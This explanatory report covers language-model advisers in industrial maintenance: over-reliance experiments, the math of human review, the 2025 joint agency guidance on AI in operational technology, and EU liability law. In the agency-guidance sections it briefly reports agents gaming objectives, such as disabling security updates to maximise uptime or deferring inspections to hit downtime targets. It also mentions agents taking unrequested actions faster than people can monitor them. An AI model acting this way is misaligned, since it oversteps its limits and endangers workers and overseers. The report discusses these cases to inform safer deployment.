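The second experiment used a simpler task and a much simpler "AI". For *Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024), researchers at Pennsylvania State University built an electric circuit that imitates part of a computer-controlled machine tool. In the real machine, a proximity sensor detects whether a safety door is closed. The circuit had nine parts: a sensor, a battery, a switch, a light bulb and five cables. Four were faulty, and participants had to find them with a multimeter and replace them.

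Fifteen people used a fault tree, which led them through the parts in a logical order. Another 15 used a display that listed all nine parts with a probability of failure for each. This display, which the paper calls an AI system, was a mock-up. The researchers assigned the probabilities at random, making sure only that a person who followed them would finish in eight checks. They later recruited 15 more people, who had no aid.

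| Aid | Average time | Parts checked | Seconds per part | Sound parts replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 390 s | 6.6 | 59 | 9 |
| Fault tree | 477 s | 8.2 | 58 | 3 |
| "AI" display | 563 s | 8.1 | 70 | 7 |

The AI group was the slowest, although the researchers had expected it to be the fastest and to report the lowest workload. Workload didn't differ significantly between the groups. The 86-second gap between the two aids was significant in a direct comparison, but when the researchers compared all three groups together, only the gap between the AI display and no aid was significant.

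Neither aid could have helped much, because eight checks is what a person would need on average when picking parts at random. If k of n parts are faulty, the average position of the last faulty one in a random order is

k × (n + 1) ÷ (k + 1) = 4 × 10 ÷ 5 = 8.

People without an aid needed only 6.6 checks. They may have noticed clues in the circuit that the fault-tree group ignored because they were following instructions. Both groups spent nearly the same time on each part, so the fault-tree group's extra checks explain why it finished later.

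The AI display also added about 12 seconds per part. The researchers attribute this mainly to the interface, but they estimate that the additional keystrokes took only 2.65 seconds per part. Participants may have spent the rest of the time reading and interpreting nine probabilities. The researchers still conclude that such an aid may raise productivity by reducing the number of checks. A system trained on real repair records might well do that, but the experiment gives no evidence for it, because the group with no aid made the fewest checks.

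The mock-up listed the faulty parts first, fourth, seventh and eighth, so half of its eight recommendations pointed to working parts. The average of 8.1 checks suggests that most people followed its advice, including the wrong recommendations. These did little harm because a multimeter shows within about a minute whether a part works. Even so, 5 of the 15 people who used the mock-up replaced at least one working part, compared with 3 of the 15 who used the fault tree, though the difference could be due to chance.

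All 45 participants were inexperienced, and the 30 in the main experiment were college students. The group without an aid was added later, without random assignment, so its members may have been quicker to begin with.

### Physicians with flawed recommendations

The clearest evidence on whether people catch wrong advice from a language model comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations whenever they wanted, alongside their usual reference material. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

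Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The 22 physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the 22 given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The accuracy of physicians' first-choice diagnoses was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

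These figures come from two separate groups of physicians, so they don't measure a decline in the same people. No group worked without the model, so the trial also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group still received sound advice on three of its six cases. Suppose those physicians did as well on the sound cases as the other group, with 90.5% correct. Their accuracy x on the flawed cases then follows from

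(90.5 + x) ÷ 2 = 76.1, so x = 61.7%.

On this estimate, the physicians got about three in five cases right when the advice was flawed, compared with nine in ten when it was sound. In ordinary use, a good model would be wrong in far fewer than half the cases. People who rarely see errors may be less alert to them, so they might catch a smaller share.

### Attention in a rescue game and at Volvo Cars

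Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, studied attention in a computer game. Thirteen people from Oklahoma State University searched a grid of rooms for victims. In two of their three rounds, they could ask a language model for directions, which appeared in a chat window. With this help, they scored more points and rescued more victims per move, but they didn't rescue significantly more victims overall. Each request also revealed the victims' health for five seconds, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the language model.

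An eye tracker showed that players spent more time looking at the chat and less looking at the map when they had the model's help. Time on the map, apparently measured as a share of viewing time, fell by 0.18 for players labelled "novices" and by 0.07 for "experts". The experts were players who had done better on two attention tests, not professional rescuers. Oveisi and Manjunatha think the experts were checking the directions against the map. That is plausible, but the researchers left testing incorrect advice for a later study, so it's unknown whether the experts would have caught more errors.

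The participants closest to plant engineers were eight software testers at Volvo Cars. In *From Logs to Lessons*, Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues (2026) asked them to trace real test failures through logs as large as 727 megabytes. In half of the sessions, the testers also had a summary written by GPT-4o. The median workload score was slightly higher with the summaries than without them (63.0 out of 100 compared with 58.5). Frustration was lower (20 compared with 30), but perceived effort was much higher (65 compared with 30). With so few people, any of these differences could be due to chance.

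Most testers read the summary at the start and didn't go back to it. Some went straight to the log and had to be reminded that there was a summary. One noticed that the summary described normal behaviour as a problem and said it might have misled somebody who didn't know the system. Another thought a bad summary would do little harm, because the tester would have to do the usual work anyway.

That argument holds only if a bad summary doesn't change how the person does the usual work. The physicians also had their own knowledge and their usual reference material, and wrong advice still affected their diagnoses. The Volvo testers may have been better protected because they read the raw log regardless, but Ekström and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the testers caught.

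No published experiment seems to have measured how often plant operators or maintenance technicians notice wrong advice from a language model. It is hard to guess how they would compare with the physicians, because an experienced technician may know very well how a machine normally runs but may also have many other alerts to deal with that day.

### When review improves on the advice

Even a reviewer who catches most errors can make the results worse. Suppose the advice is wrong at rate e. People correct a share c of the wrong advice, and they wrongly override a share o of the right advice. After review, the share of correct decisions is

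(1 − e) × (1 − o) + e × c.

Without review it is 1 − e. Review therefore helps only when

e × c > (1 − e) × o.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 recommendations when people correct 60% of the wrong ones and override 5% of the right ones.

| Wrong advice | Errors corrected | Right advice overridden | Correct before review | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 40 | 80% | 88% |
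| 10% | 60 | 45 | 90% | 91.5% |
| 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 95% | 93.25% |
| 1% | 6 | 49.5 | 99% | 94.65% |

Review by the same people helps when the advice is wrong 10% of the time and does harm at 5%. The break-even point is e = o ÷ (o + c), which here is 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or 7.7%. Installing a better model could therefore make a useful review harmful, even if the reviewers don't change. If the advice were wrong 1% of the time, reviewers would have to override less than 0.6% of the right recommendations for the review to help.

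The medical trial allows a rough estimate of the break-even point with real people. Physicians given error-free advice chose the wrong diagnosis 9.5% of the time. If all of those cases were wrong overrides, and physicians given flawed advice corrected 62% of the errors, the break-even point would be about 13%. Some physicians may never have looked at the recommendation, though, so the true rate of overriding could be lower.

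The formula gives every mistake equal weight, but mistakes in a plant seldom cost the same. If carrying out a wrong work order costs ten times as much as rejecting a correct one, the left side of the inequality is multiplied by ten and the break-even point falls from 7.7% to 0.8%. That weighting may be fair for an unneeded compressor overhaul, but when the advice is a warning that a bearing is about to fail, rejecting correct advice is probably the more expensive mistake. A company would need separate estimates for different kinds of job.

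The company would also need to know the catch rate, c, and the override rate, o, neither of which has been published for any deployment covered so far. Measuring them wouldn't take a large study. If 20 technicians each judged 30 recorded cases, three of them with wrong advice, the company would have 60 judgments of wrong advice and 540 of right advice. A catch rate of 60% would have a standard error of about 6 points, and an override rate of 5% would have one of about 1 point. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because answers from the same technician tend to be similar.

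### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

The inequality also treats c as fixed, but c may fall as the advice improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, yet leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator also has to watch the automation for failures, although people find it very difficult to stay attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

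Bainbridge's other main point was that operators who only monitor a process don't get the constant practice and feedback that build skill in those who control it every day, yet they may have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. She noted that the early automated plants worked partly because their operators had once run the process by hand, which the next generation would not have done. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

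The same could happen to the engineer with the cooling-water pump, who can now split the vibration into its frequencies and recognise the peak at 80 knocks a second. After five years of approving "worn bearing" diagnoses, that engineer may no longer look at the frequencies, and a newly hired colleague may never have learned to. If the model then reports a worn bearing but misses the crooked shaft, neither is likely to object.

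Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that slower mental arithmetic matters little when calculators are reliable. They worry more about language models because people use them for reasoning and judgement across many tasks, and the models are not reliable enough to replace those skills. By the same reasoning, it would matter little if a plant's staff forgot how to look up part numbers, but they would still need to know how to tell whether a diagnosis fits the measurements.

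The experiments here are too short to measure any of this, since the formaldehyde tasks lasted at most 18 minutes. A company could track it by having engineers diagnose a few old cases without help every year and comparing the scores. At Volvo Cars, testers said newcomers learn mostly through hands-on practice, and several hoped the summaries would make it easier to get started. But the testers also thought newcomers were the ones a wrong summary might mislead, and newcomers who read a summary instead of the log get less practice.

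### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to hide the model's diagnosis until the engineer has entered one. The engineer then can't simply agree with the model, and also gets regular practice at diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs in 2021, in an online experiment with 199 people who used AI suggestions to choose ingredients for meals. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a plant that hid the diagnosis could expect complaints. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

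The two diagnoses are most useful when they differ. If an engineer is right in 70% of cases, the model is right in 90%, and their errors are independent, then both are right in 63% of cases, only the model is right in 27%, only the engineer is right in 7%, and both are wrong in 3%. When exactly one is right, it is the model about four times out of five, so an engineer who always kept their first diagnosis would lower the accuracy. It is better to treat a disagreement as a reason to take another measurement. When the two agree, they are wrong at most 3 times in 66, or 4.5%. The real figure would be higher because errors are rarely independent in practice. For example, a misleading work order can lead both to a wrong diagnosis.

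The drawback of this rule is that the engineer does the full diagnosis every time, which uses up most of the time the model was supposed to save. A company could limit the rule to expensive repairs and a random tenth of the rest. Some of the Volvo testers read the log before the summary without being told to, so the habit comes naturally to at least some experienced people.

### Explanations that are easy to check

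An explanation can make over-reliance worse if it only makes the advice sound better. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models state invented content as fluently and confidently as facts, and that citations and structure can make an answer look more authoritative. But explanations can also help. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze.

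An engineer can check "There is a peak at 80 knocks a second, and this bearing's outer ring should produce 80" against the pump's vibration plot in a minute, whereas "the vibration pattern is consistent with bearing wear" gives the engineer nothing to check. The summaries at Volvo Cars included index numbers that pointed to individual log messages, and one tester wanted the tool to highlight the lines behind each conclusion. Evidence like this helps the engineer check the model's claims, but the engineer could check every line and still miss a cause that the model never mentioned.

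Showing less may also help. In the machine-tool study, the researchers estimated that listing only the two most likely parts would save 8.4 seconds and reduce working-memory load by 15%. They calculated this from a model of the steps a user goes through and didn't test it on people. A shorter list also leaves out the right part more often, which could waste much more time than the list saves.

Software can do some checks without a person. In the formaldehyde simulator, the software compared every exact setting with the range from the influence diagram before the operator saw the setting, so this check didn't depend on how alert the operator was.

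### Training and drills

Training is the easiest remedy for companies to adopt, but the medical trial gives reason to doubt that it is enough. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training prevented a larger drop.

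Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, list several other proposals, including making people more accountable for their decisions and running "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend too much on an AI system. They caution that how well these measures work depends heavily on the task and the people, and that people often delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so forcing them to do without it goes against their incentives. No trial has yet shown that drills help plant staff catch more wrong advice.

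A maintenance department could run drills with little effort. Once a day, the software would add a wrong draft order to a planner's queue and block it if the planner approved it. After 20 working days, a planner who had caught 12 of the 20 would have an estimated catch rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39–78%. That is too wide to judge one person, but pooling the results of ten planners at the same rate would narrow it to about 53–67%. The drills would also make errors more common, which might keep planners more alert, and planners would get feedback on each miss, which in ordinary work comes late or never.

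The drill should include some correct recommendations that look odd. Otherwise planners could learn to reject anything unusual, which would make them catch more wrong advice but also override more correct advice.

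## Nine security agencies' guidance on AI in industrial systems

Official advice on AI in industrial plants relies heavily on human reviewers. On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance for companies that run power plants, water systems and other critical infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre led the work. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

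The guidance is voluntary, and companies' binding duties come from other sources. The six companies named as contributors are BP, which runs industrial plants, and five companies that sell networking or security products (Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks).

The agencies first ask companies to check whether an established tool would do the job. For the cooling-water pump, an alarm limit and ordinary vibration software might be enough. A press release from the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) is stricter and advises companies to add AI only when the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

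### The Purdue model

The agencies use the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University developed in the 1990s, to describe where AI fits in a plant. The model sorts a company's computers into levels by how close they are to the physical equipment. The third column applies the model to the pump.

| Level | What it contains | On the pump | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors and valves | Vibration sensor | Supplies data for training models |
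| 1 | Controllers | Controller that starts and stops the motor | Small models that spot anomalies on the spot |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Alarm at 4.5 mm/s | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past readings | A year of vibration readings | Predictive maintenance, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Usually the maintenance management system | Language models and agents, analysis of exported data |

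According to CISA and its partners, companies typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies are describing common practice and don't forbid other arrangements. At level 3 they allow for "AI models" that advise operators, and they don't exclude language models.

Condition Insight fits the usual pattern because it works from records in the maintenance system. The reactor testbed doesn't, because it sent live readings from a level 1 controller to GPT-4o. That was reasonable in a laboratory, but a power plant that copied the design would connect its lowest levels to an outside company's servers.

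Many plants also separate the levels less clearly in practice than in theory. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports on cyberattacks that affected hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices were reachable from the internet and shared a network with office equipment. At such a site, putting the language model at level 4 gives little protection, because nothing separates level 4 from the pumps.

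### The rule on safety decisions

The agencies' firmest rule is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", though this wording stops short of a ban. Their main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and that language models hallucinate. They also mention that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same readings can produce different answers.

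Models have improved since the agencies wrote this, but the rule applies to good models too, because engineers have to show that a safety system meets a very low failure rate. IEC 61508, the international functional safety standard that the agencies cite, has four levels for systems that rarely have to act. At the second level, the system must fail in fewer than 1 in 100 cases where the plant needs it, and at the third in fewer than 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, a language model would need about 300 correct answers in a row to support a claim that it meets the second level, and 3,000 for the third. Engineers would probably have to restart the count for each new version of the model. A relay that cuts the motor at 9 millimetres per second is much easier to test.

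The guidance doesn't define a "safety decision", and some maintenance advice is hard to classify. Postponing the pump's new bearing by a month is normally a question of cost, but it affects safety if the pump cools a vessel that could burst. The work order looks the same in both cases. The agencies recognise that false information can lead a human decision-maker into unsafe conditions, so keeping the decision with a person doesn't fully solve the problem. A plant could list the machines whose failure might hurt someone and let the model bring their inspections forward but never delay them.

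### Sending data out of the plant

A language model on the business network needs readings from the levels below. The simplest connection gives the AI software an account on the historian, so it can fetch any reading stored there. But anyone who takes over the software then also has a way into the plant's network.

CISA and its partners prefer a "push" arrangement, in which a program inside the plant sends selected data out and the AI software gets no lasting access into the plant. For data going to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area where the company can audit what passes through. A company can enforce one-way transfer with a data diode, a device whose hardware can carry signals in only one direction.

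This makes agents less flexible. An agent like those in AssetOpsBench could query only the exported copy, which may be out of date or lack the measurement it needs. Suppose the plant exports one vibration reading a minute. Software needs more than 160 samples a second to detect the bearing's 80 knocks a second, so the exported data would lack the evidence for the diagnosis. Exporting all the raw samples would be wasteful. The agencies suggest moving only the "features or summaries" that the AI requires, so a program inside the plant could calculate the size of the 80-per-second peak and send that one number. An engineer would have to decide in advance which peaks matter.

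Exporting data also creates a privacy problem. The agencies advise companies not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by outside firms. They consider equipment lists and network diagrams particularly valuable to attackers. They suggest asking vendors whether a product can run on site, as Neutron does at Diablo Canyon. Running on site may require expensive hardware or a weaker model.

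One-way transfer of data out of the plant stops the model from sending a command to the pump, but an engineer can still read wrong advice from the model and act on it.

### Change management and logs

For AI that only gives advice, the agencies suggest passing its recommendations through the plant's existing change management, where someone proposes a change, others assess its effects, and an authorised person approves it and records how to undo it. If a model recommends raising the pump's alarm limit from 4.5 to 6, the reviewers would ask why an engineer chose 4.5 and which other systems depend on it.

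That works well for limits and settings, but it covers much less of the ordinary advice, because many plants exempt like-for-like replacements from change management. Advice to replace a worn bearing would go through the work-order process instead, where the check may be a single planner who has sixty drafts to read.

The agencies are more cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. They want companies to limit such control unless a person is in the loop, and to add points where a safety limit or an independent sensor triggers a human decision.

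CISA and its partners also ask companies to log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from any human user's. If an agent worked through an engineer's login, its orders would look like the engineer's own. After a pump fails, an investigator needs the logged inputs to tell whether the model ignored the vibration reading or never received it.

One example in the guidance is about monitoring a predictive maintenance system that can read plant data but not change it. Besides the logs, the agencies suggest a statistical test for outliers in the predicted downtime. If the system usually predicts 6 to 8 hours and suddenly predicts 60, the test would flag it. But the test won't detect that the system has missed a cracked bearing, because the predictions will stay at 6 to 8 hours.

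### Falling back to operation without AI

The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual work. A company should set thresholds for switching back, and its emergency plans should explain how to bypass the AI.

If a language model gives maintenance advice, working without it is fairly easy. When it goes down, the pump keeps running, the alarm still works, and engineers can read the records themselves. Working without the model is harder if a company has dropped its routine inspections because the model seemed to make them unnecessary. The company then has no inspection schedule to return to, and perhaps too few technicians.

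Manual control of a whole plant is much harder to sustain. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, describes a November report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group. The coalition cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. Others may have been able to sustain part of their operations. The answers suggest that a plan to "revert to manual" may not work for longer than two days, although the question wasn't about losing an AI adviser.

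The agencies don't say how to choose a threshold for switching back, and missed failures make poor triggers because they are rare. If a system is expected to catch 90% of failures and the plant has ten a year, it will miss three or more in about 7% of years even when it performs as expected. A plant that switched back after three misses would occasionally drop a good system, and it would already have had three breakdowns. Testing the system on recorded faults would be quicker.

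### The generator example

The most detailed maintenance case in the guidance is about a fictional company that considers using AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company needs past sensor readings and repair records, and "reliable predictive failure detection". False alarms must be rare and come with enough context to act on. The data traffic must not push network use above 80% of capacity. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness improves by 10%.

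The assessment lists only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. It omits the risk that the system overlooks a failing generator, which could cut the company's power without warning and injure someone nearby. The requirement for reliable detection covers this in principle, but unlike the network traffic, it has no number attached. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies do warn that operators may miss safety information when the AI misses it.

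Checking the targets wouldn't reveal the problem either. Suppose the generator fails ten times over several years, each failure causes the same downtime, and a planned repair causes none. Catching three failures would reduce downtime by 30%, so a system that missed the other seven would still meet the downtime target. The company could also meet the cost target by doing less maintenance, which saves money immediately but may cause failures later.

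The targets also don't fit together very well. Overall equipment effectiveness is

availability × performance × quality,

where availability is the share of planned time that the machine runs. If a generator is available 90% of the time, cutting its downtime by a quarter raises that to 92.5%, a relative improvement of under 3%. For lower downtime alone to produce a 10% improvement, the generator would have to be out of service at least 29% of the time to begin with. The rest would have to come from better output while it runs, which a failure predictor affects only indirectly.

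A company using this example as a template should add a line for missed failures that states the largest share of failures it will accept missing and the damage a missed failure would do.

### Why false alarms outnumber true ones

CISA and its partners say companies should know how often a system raises false alarms and misses faults, and should compare the rate of false alarms with the base rate of real ones. They don't work through an example.

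Imagine 1,000 machines, of which 10 are about to fail. A system detects 90% of failing machines and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. It gives 9 true warnings and misses one failure. It also flags 5% of the 990 healthy machines, which is about 50 false warnings. The share of warnings that are true is

(b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of machines about to fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here that is 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or 15%.

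| About to fail, of 1,000 | False-alarm rate | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |

The last row can mislead buyers. A vendor that demonstrates its system on a collection of machines with many faults can truthfully report that two thirds of its warnings are right. At a plant where failures are ten times rarer, more than five out of six warnings from the same system are wrong.

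Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. The system in the first row classifies 95% of the machines correctly, but a program that never gave a warning would classify 99% correctly. The generator example's requirement that false alarms be "rare" has a similar weakness. False alarms on 5% of healthy machines may sound rare, but most of the warnings a technician answers would be false.

A system with many false alarms can still be useful. If each warning takes two hours to check, the plant spends 117 hours to find nine failures, or 13 hours for each. That is worthwhile if a breakdown stops production for days. The larger danger is that technicians will start skipping checks because most of them find nothing wrong.

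A language model could help by reading the work orders and dismissing warnings that have an innocent explanation. Suppose it correctly dismisses 80% of the false warnings but also dismisses 10% of the true ones. About 10 false warnings and 8 true ones would remain, so the share of true warnings would rise from 15% to 45%. The expected number of missed failures would nearly double, from 1 to 1.9. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a breakdown. Technicians would probably like the change even if the missed failures outweighed the benefit, because they would make far fewer wasted trips.

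### The reliance on human review

CISA and its partners write that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and present human review as a way to detect and correct the AI's mistakes. They also warn that people may rely on AI too much, lose their manual skills and misread its outputs. Both points are probably true, so it is a problem that the agencies ask for performance indicators for the AI but not for the people checking it. Experiments suggest that even trained people often follow wrong advice.

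The agencies' best remedy is to train staff to check the AI against something independent, such as another vibration or temperature sensor, a voltage reading, or their own senses. An engineer who puts a hand-held vibration meter on a pump gets evidence that doesn't depend on the model or the data it received.

The advice on explanations is weaker. The agencies first recommend that operators ask for clear documentation of how the AI reached its decisions. Later they write that language models are often opaque and that it is "an open question" whether explanation tools would be adequate for industrial systems. The later passage is more realistic, because when an engineer asks a language model to explain a diagnosis, the model writes more text, which may not describe how it reached that diagnosis.

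The agencies also want vendors to notify customers when they find signs that their AI can give improper advice. Any language model can give improper advice, so a contract clause worded that way would produce either constant notices or none. A company could ask for something narrower, such as notice of any repeated error about a type of equipment it owns.

### Official guidance since then

Five months later, on 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced separate guidance on AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which it wrote with five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance mainly covers office and business IT, and refers readers to the December principles for industrial systems.

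The stricter, central advice from ASD's ACSC, the Australian centre, and its partners is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. A system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent. An agent that chose for itself when to ask the planner could fail to ask when it was confident but wrong.

It's hard to say whether the chiller agent's work would qualify, because an order to inspect a filter is low-risk but an order to overhaul a compressor isn't. Both orders draw on the plant's equipment records, which the December guidance treats as sensitive. Read strictly, the May guidance would keep agents away from most maintenance records at a power plant. But the guidance also includes rules for high-stakes actions, and those rules would be unnecessary if everyone followed its central advice.

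One of those rules is that several agents should approve actions with moderate stakes, and a person should also approve those with high stakes. If two agents each miss 20% of bad work orders and their errors are independent, together they miss 4%. But two agents that run on the same model and read the same records will tend to make the same mistakes, so together they could still miss close to 20%.

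ASD's ACSC and its partners also describe an agent told to maximise a computer system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. In the fictional generator project, an agent rewarded for a 25% cut in downtime might similarly put off inspections that require a shutdown, and the downtime figures would look good until the generator failed.

Agents are also hard to keep track of, because they can work faster than people can monitor them and their logs are long and repetitive. The December guidance calls for complete logs, but if nobody has time to read them, they are useful mostly after an accident.

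The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans more specific guidance, a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure that is meant to turn general risk management into practical steps. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) gives examples including plant monitoring that checks for conditions outside those its developers verified, and diagnostic assistants whose recommendations an auditor can trace. NIST doesn't seem to have published a draft of the profile yet.

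NIST is also revising its main guide to industrial security. In a call for comments that closed in February, it proposed new or expanded guidance on AI, machine learning and digital twins. NIST released the draft in September, but the announcement of the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) doesn't list AI among the main changes. For now, the December principles are the most direct official advice on using a language model in a plant.

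NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) adds ten voluntary practices for incidents in which highly capable agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. It is mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, but the practices may also apply to companies that use them.

### How industry responded

Early reactions came largely from security vendors. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, Marcus Fowler, who heads Darktrace Federal, welcomed the guidance's caution about language models in safety decisions and its emphasis on anomaly detection, which Darktrace sells. Darktrace also contributed to the guidance. James Maude of BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing access rights, wanted companies to reduce permanent access rights. Both points are sensible,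 but neither man discussed what it would cost a plant to follow the guidance.

John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the recommendations in the industry coalition's November report were good and that companies had needed them 15 or 20 years ago. In his view, people who write such guidance often don't understand old equipment, some of which a plant can't replace or even separate from the rest of its network without disrupting essential services. His comments also apply to much of the agencies' advice.

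The agencies acknowledge that older equipment complicates AI projects, but they give little help to a plant that can't separate its networks. Such a plant could still use a language model on manuals and copies of work orders that someone exports by hand, because this requires no connection to the machines.

In October, the coalition asked CISA for a binding directive on industrial systems that federal agencies own, Greig reports. Private companies would remain free to ignore the December principles, but in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects compliance demands on AI agents to grow and advises companies to keep records of how they reduced the risks.

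## The law on who answers when advice is followed

Who pays when a recommendation goes wrong depends on workplace law, product liability, contracts and, for some systems, the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The nine agencies' guidance can't determine this because it is voluntary. A hypothetical accident at an EU plant shows how these laws and contracts apply together.

### The accident and its four possible defendants

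A cooling-water pump's bearing vibrates at 5 millimetres per second, above the alarm threshold of 4.5. Maintenance software with a language model recommends postponing the bearing's replacement for six weeks, until a planned shutdown. Its draft includes a note from the spring ("brg noisy, greased, ok") but omits that the vibration has been rising for forty days. An engineer approves the postponement along with thirty other drafts that afternoon. Three weeks later the bearing seizes. The safety relay cuts the motor, but the coupling between motor and pump has already shattered, and a piece of it breaks a worker's arm.

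The worker could blame the engineer, the operating company that employs them both, the supplier of the maintenance software, or the company that made the language model and sells the supplier access to it. Suppose the injury costs the worker €200,000, and the broken pump and lost production cost the operating company €900,000.

### The engineer and the employer

EU workplace law puts the main duty on the employer. The 1989 Framework Directive makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect related to the work. Hiring outside specialists doesn't release them, and neither do workers' own duties to take care. A 2009 directive on work equipment also requires employers to keep machines safe through adequate maintenance. Neither directive has an exception for advice from software. The company chose the software and set the engineer's workload, so a labour inspector would probably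 start with those decisions.

Compensation for injured workers varies by country. In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays the worker, who generally can't sue the employer or a colleague unless they caused the accident on purpose. The insurer can recover its costs from them if they were grossly negligent. It also takes over the worker's claims against outside companies, so it may sue the software supplier, and it can better afford technical experts than an injured worker can.

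The engineer is therefore unlikely to pay damages personally, at least in Germany, and has more to fear from dismissal or prosecution. Negligently injuring someone is a crime in many countries, and in Germany companies can be fined but only individuals can be convicted. A court would have to decide whether a careful engineer would have noticed the rising vibration. If the trend was one click away, failing to look was careless. The case against the engineer is much weaker if the software never retrieved the trend and the engineer had no reason to suspect a problem.

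### When the AI Act treats a maintenance adviser as high-risk

The AI Act sets duties for companies that make or use AI, with fines for breaches, but it doesn't determine who compensates the worker. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include AI meant to serve as a safety component in running utilities (water, gas, heating and electricity), road traffic or critical digital infrastructure.

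An ordinary factory isn't on that list, so the software in the accident wouldn't be high-risk under Annex III, however much harm its advice could do. If the same pump ran at a waterworks, the software's classification would depend on what "safety component" means.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets two tests. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or automation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier sets the intended purpose, so it can avoid the first test by selling its product as a way to reduce downtime. The second test would still apply, because it depends on what happens when the software fails.

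The Act's *Recital 55* describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but aren't needed for it to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres.

The European Commission published draft guidance on these terms in May. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft narrows the rule considerably by requiring the company using the software to be a "critical entity". National governments designate these entities under a separate EU law on resilience. A small waterworks without that designation could use the same software on the same pump and stay outside the high-risk rules.

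The draft also lists safety functions, including detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if left unaddressed. That seems to describe a pump adviser quite well, but the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on its AI Act help site, mostly suggest otherwise. In one, a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines is out of scope because it doesn't control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently.

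| Where the adviser works | Probable status under Annex III | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factory | Not high-risk | The factory isn't listed infrastructure |
| Waterworks with no "critical entity" designation | Not high-risk | The draft requires the designation |
| Designated waterworks with independent trips and regular inspections | Probably not high-risk | It resembles the gas-pipeline example |
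| Designated waterworks that dropped its inspections because of the adviser | Probably high-risk | A missed fault could now endanger people |

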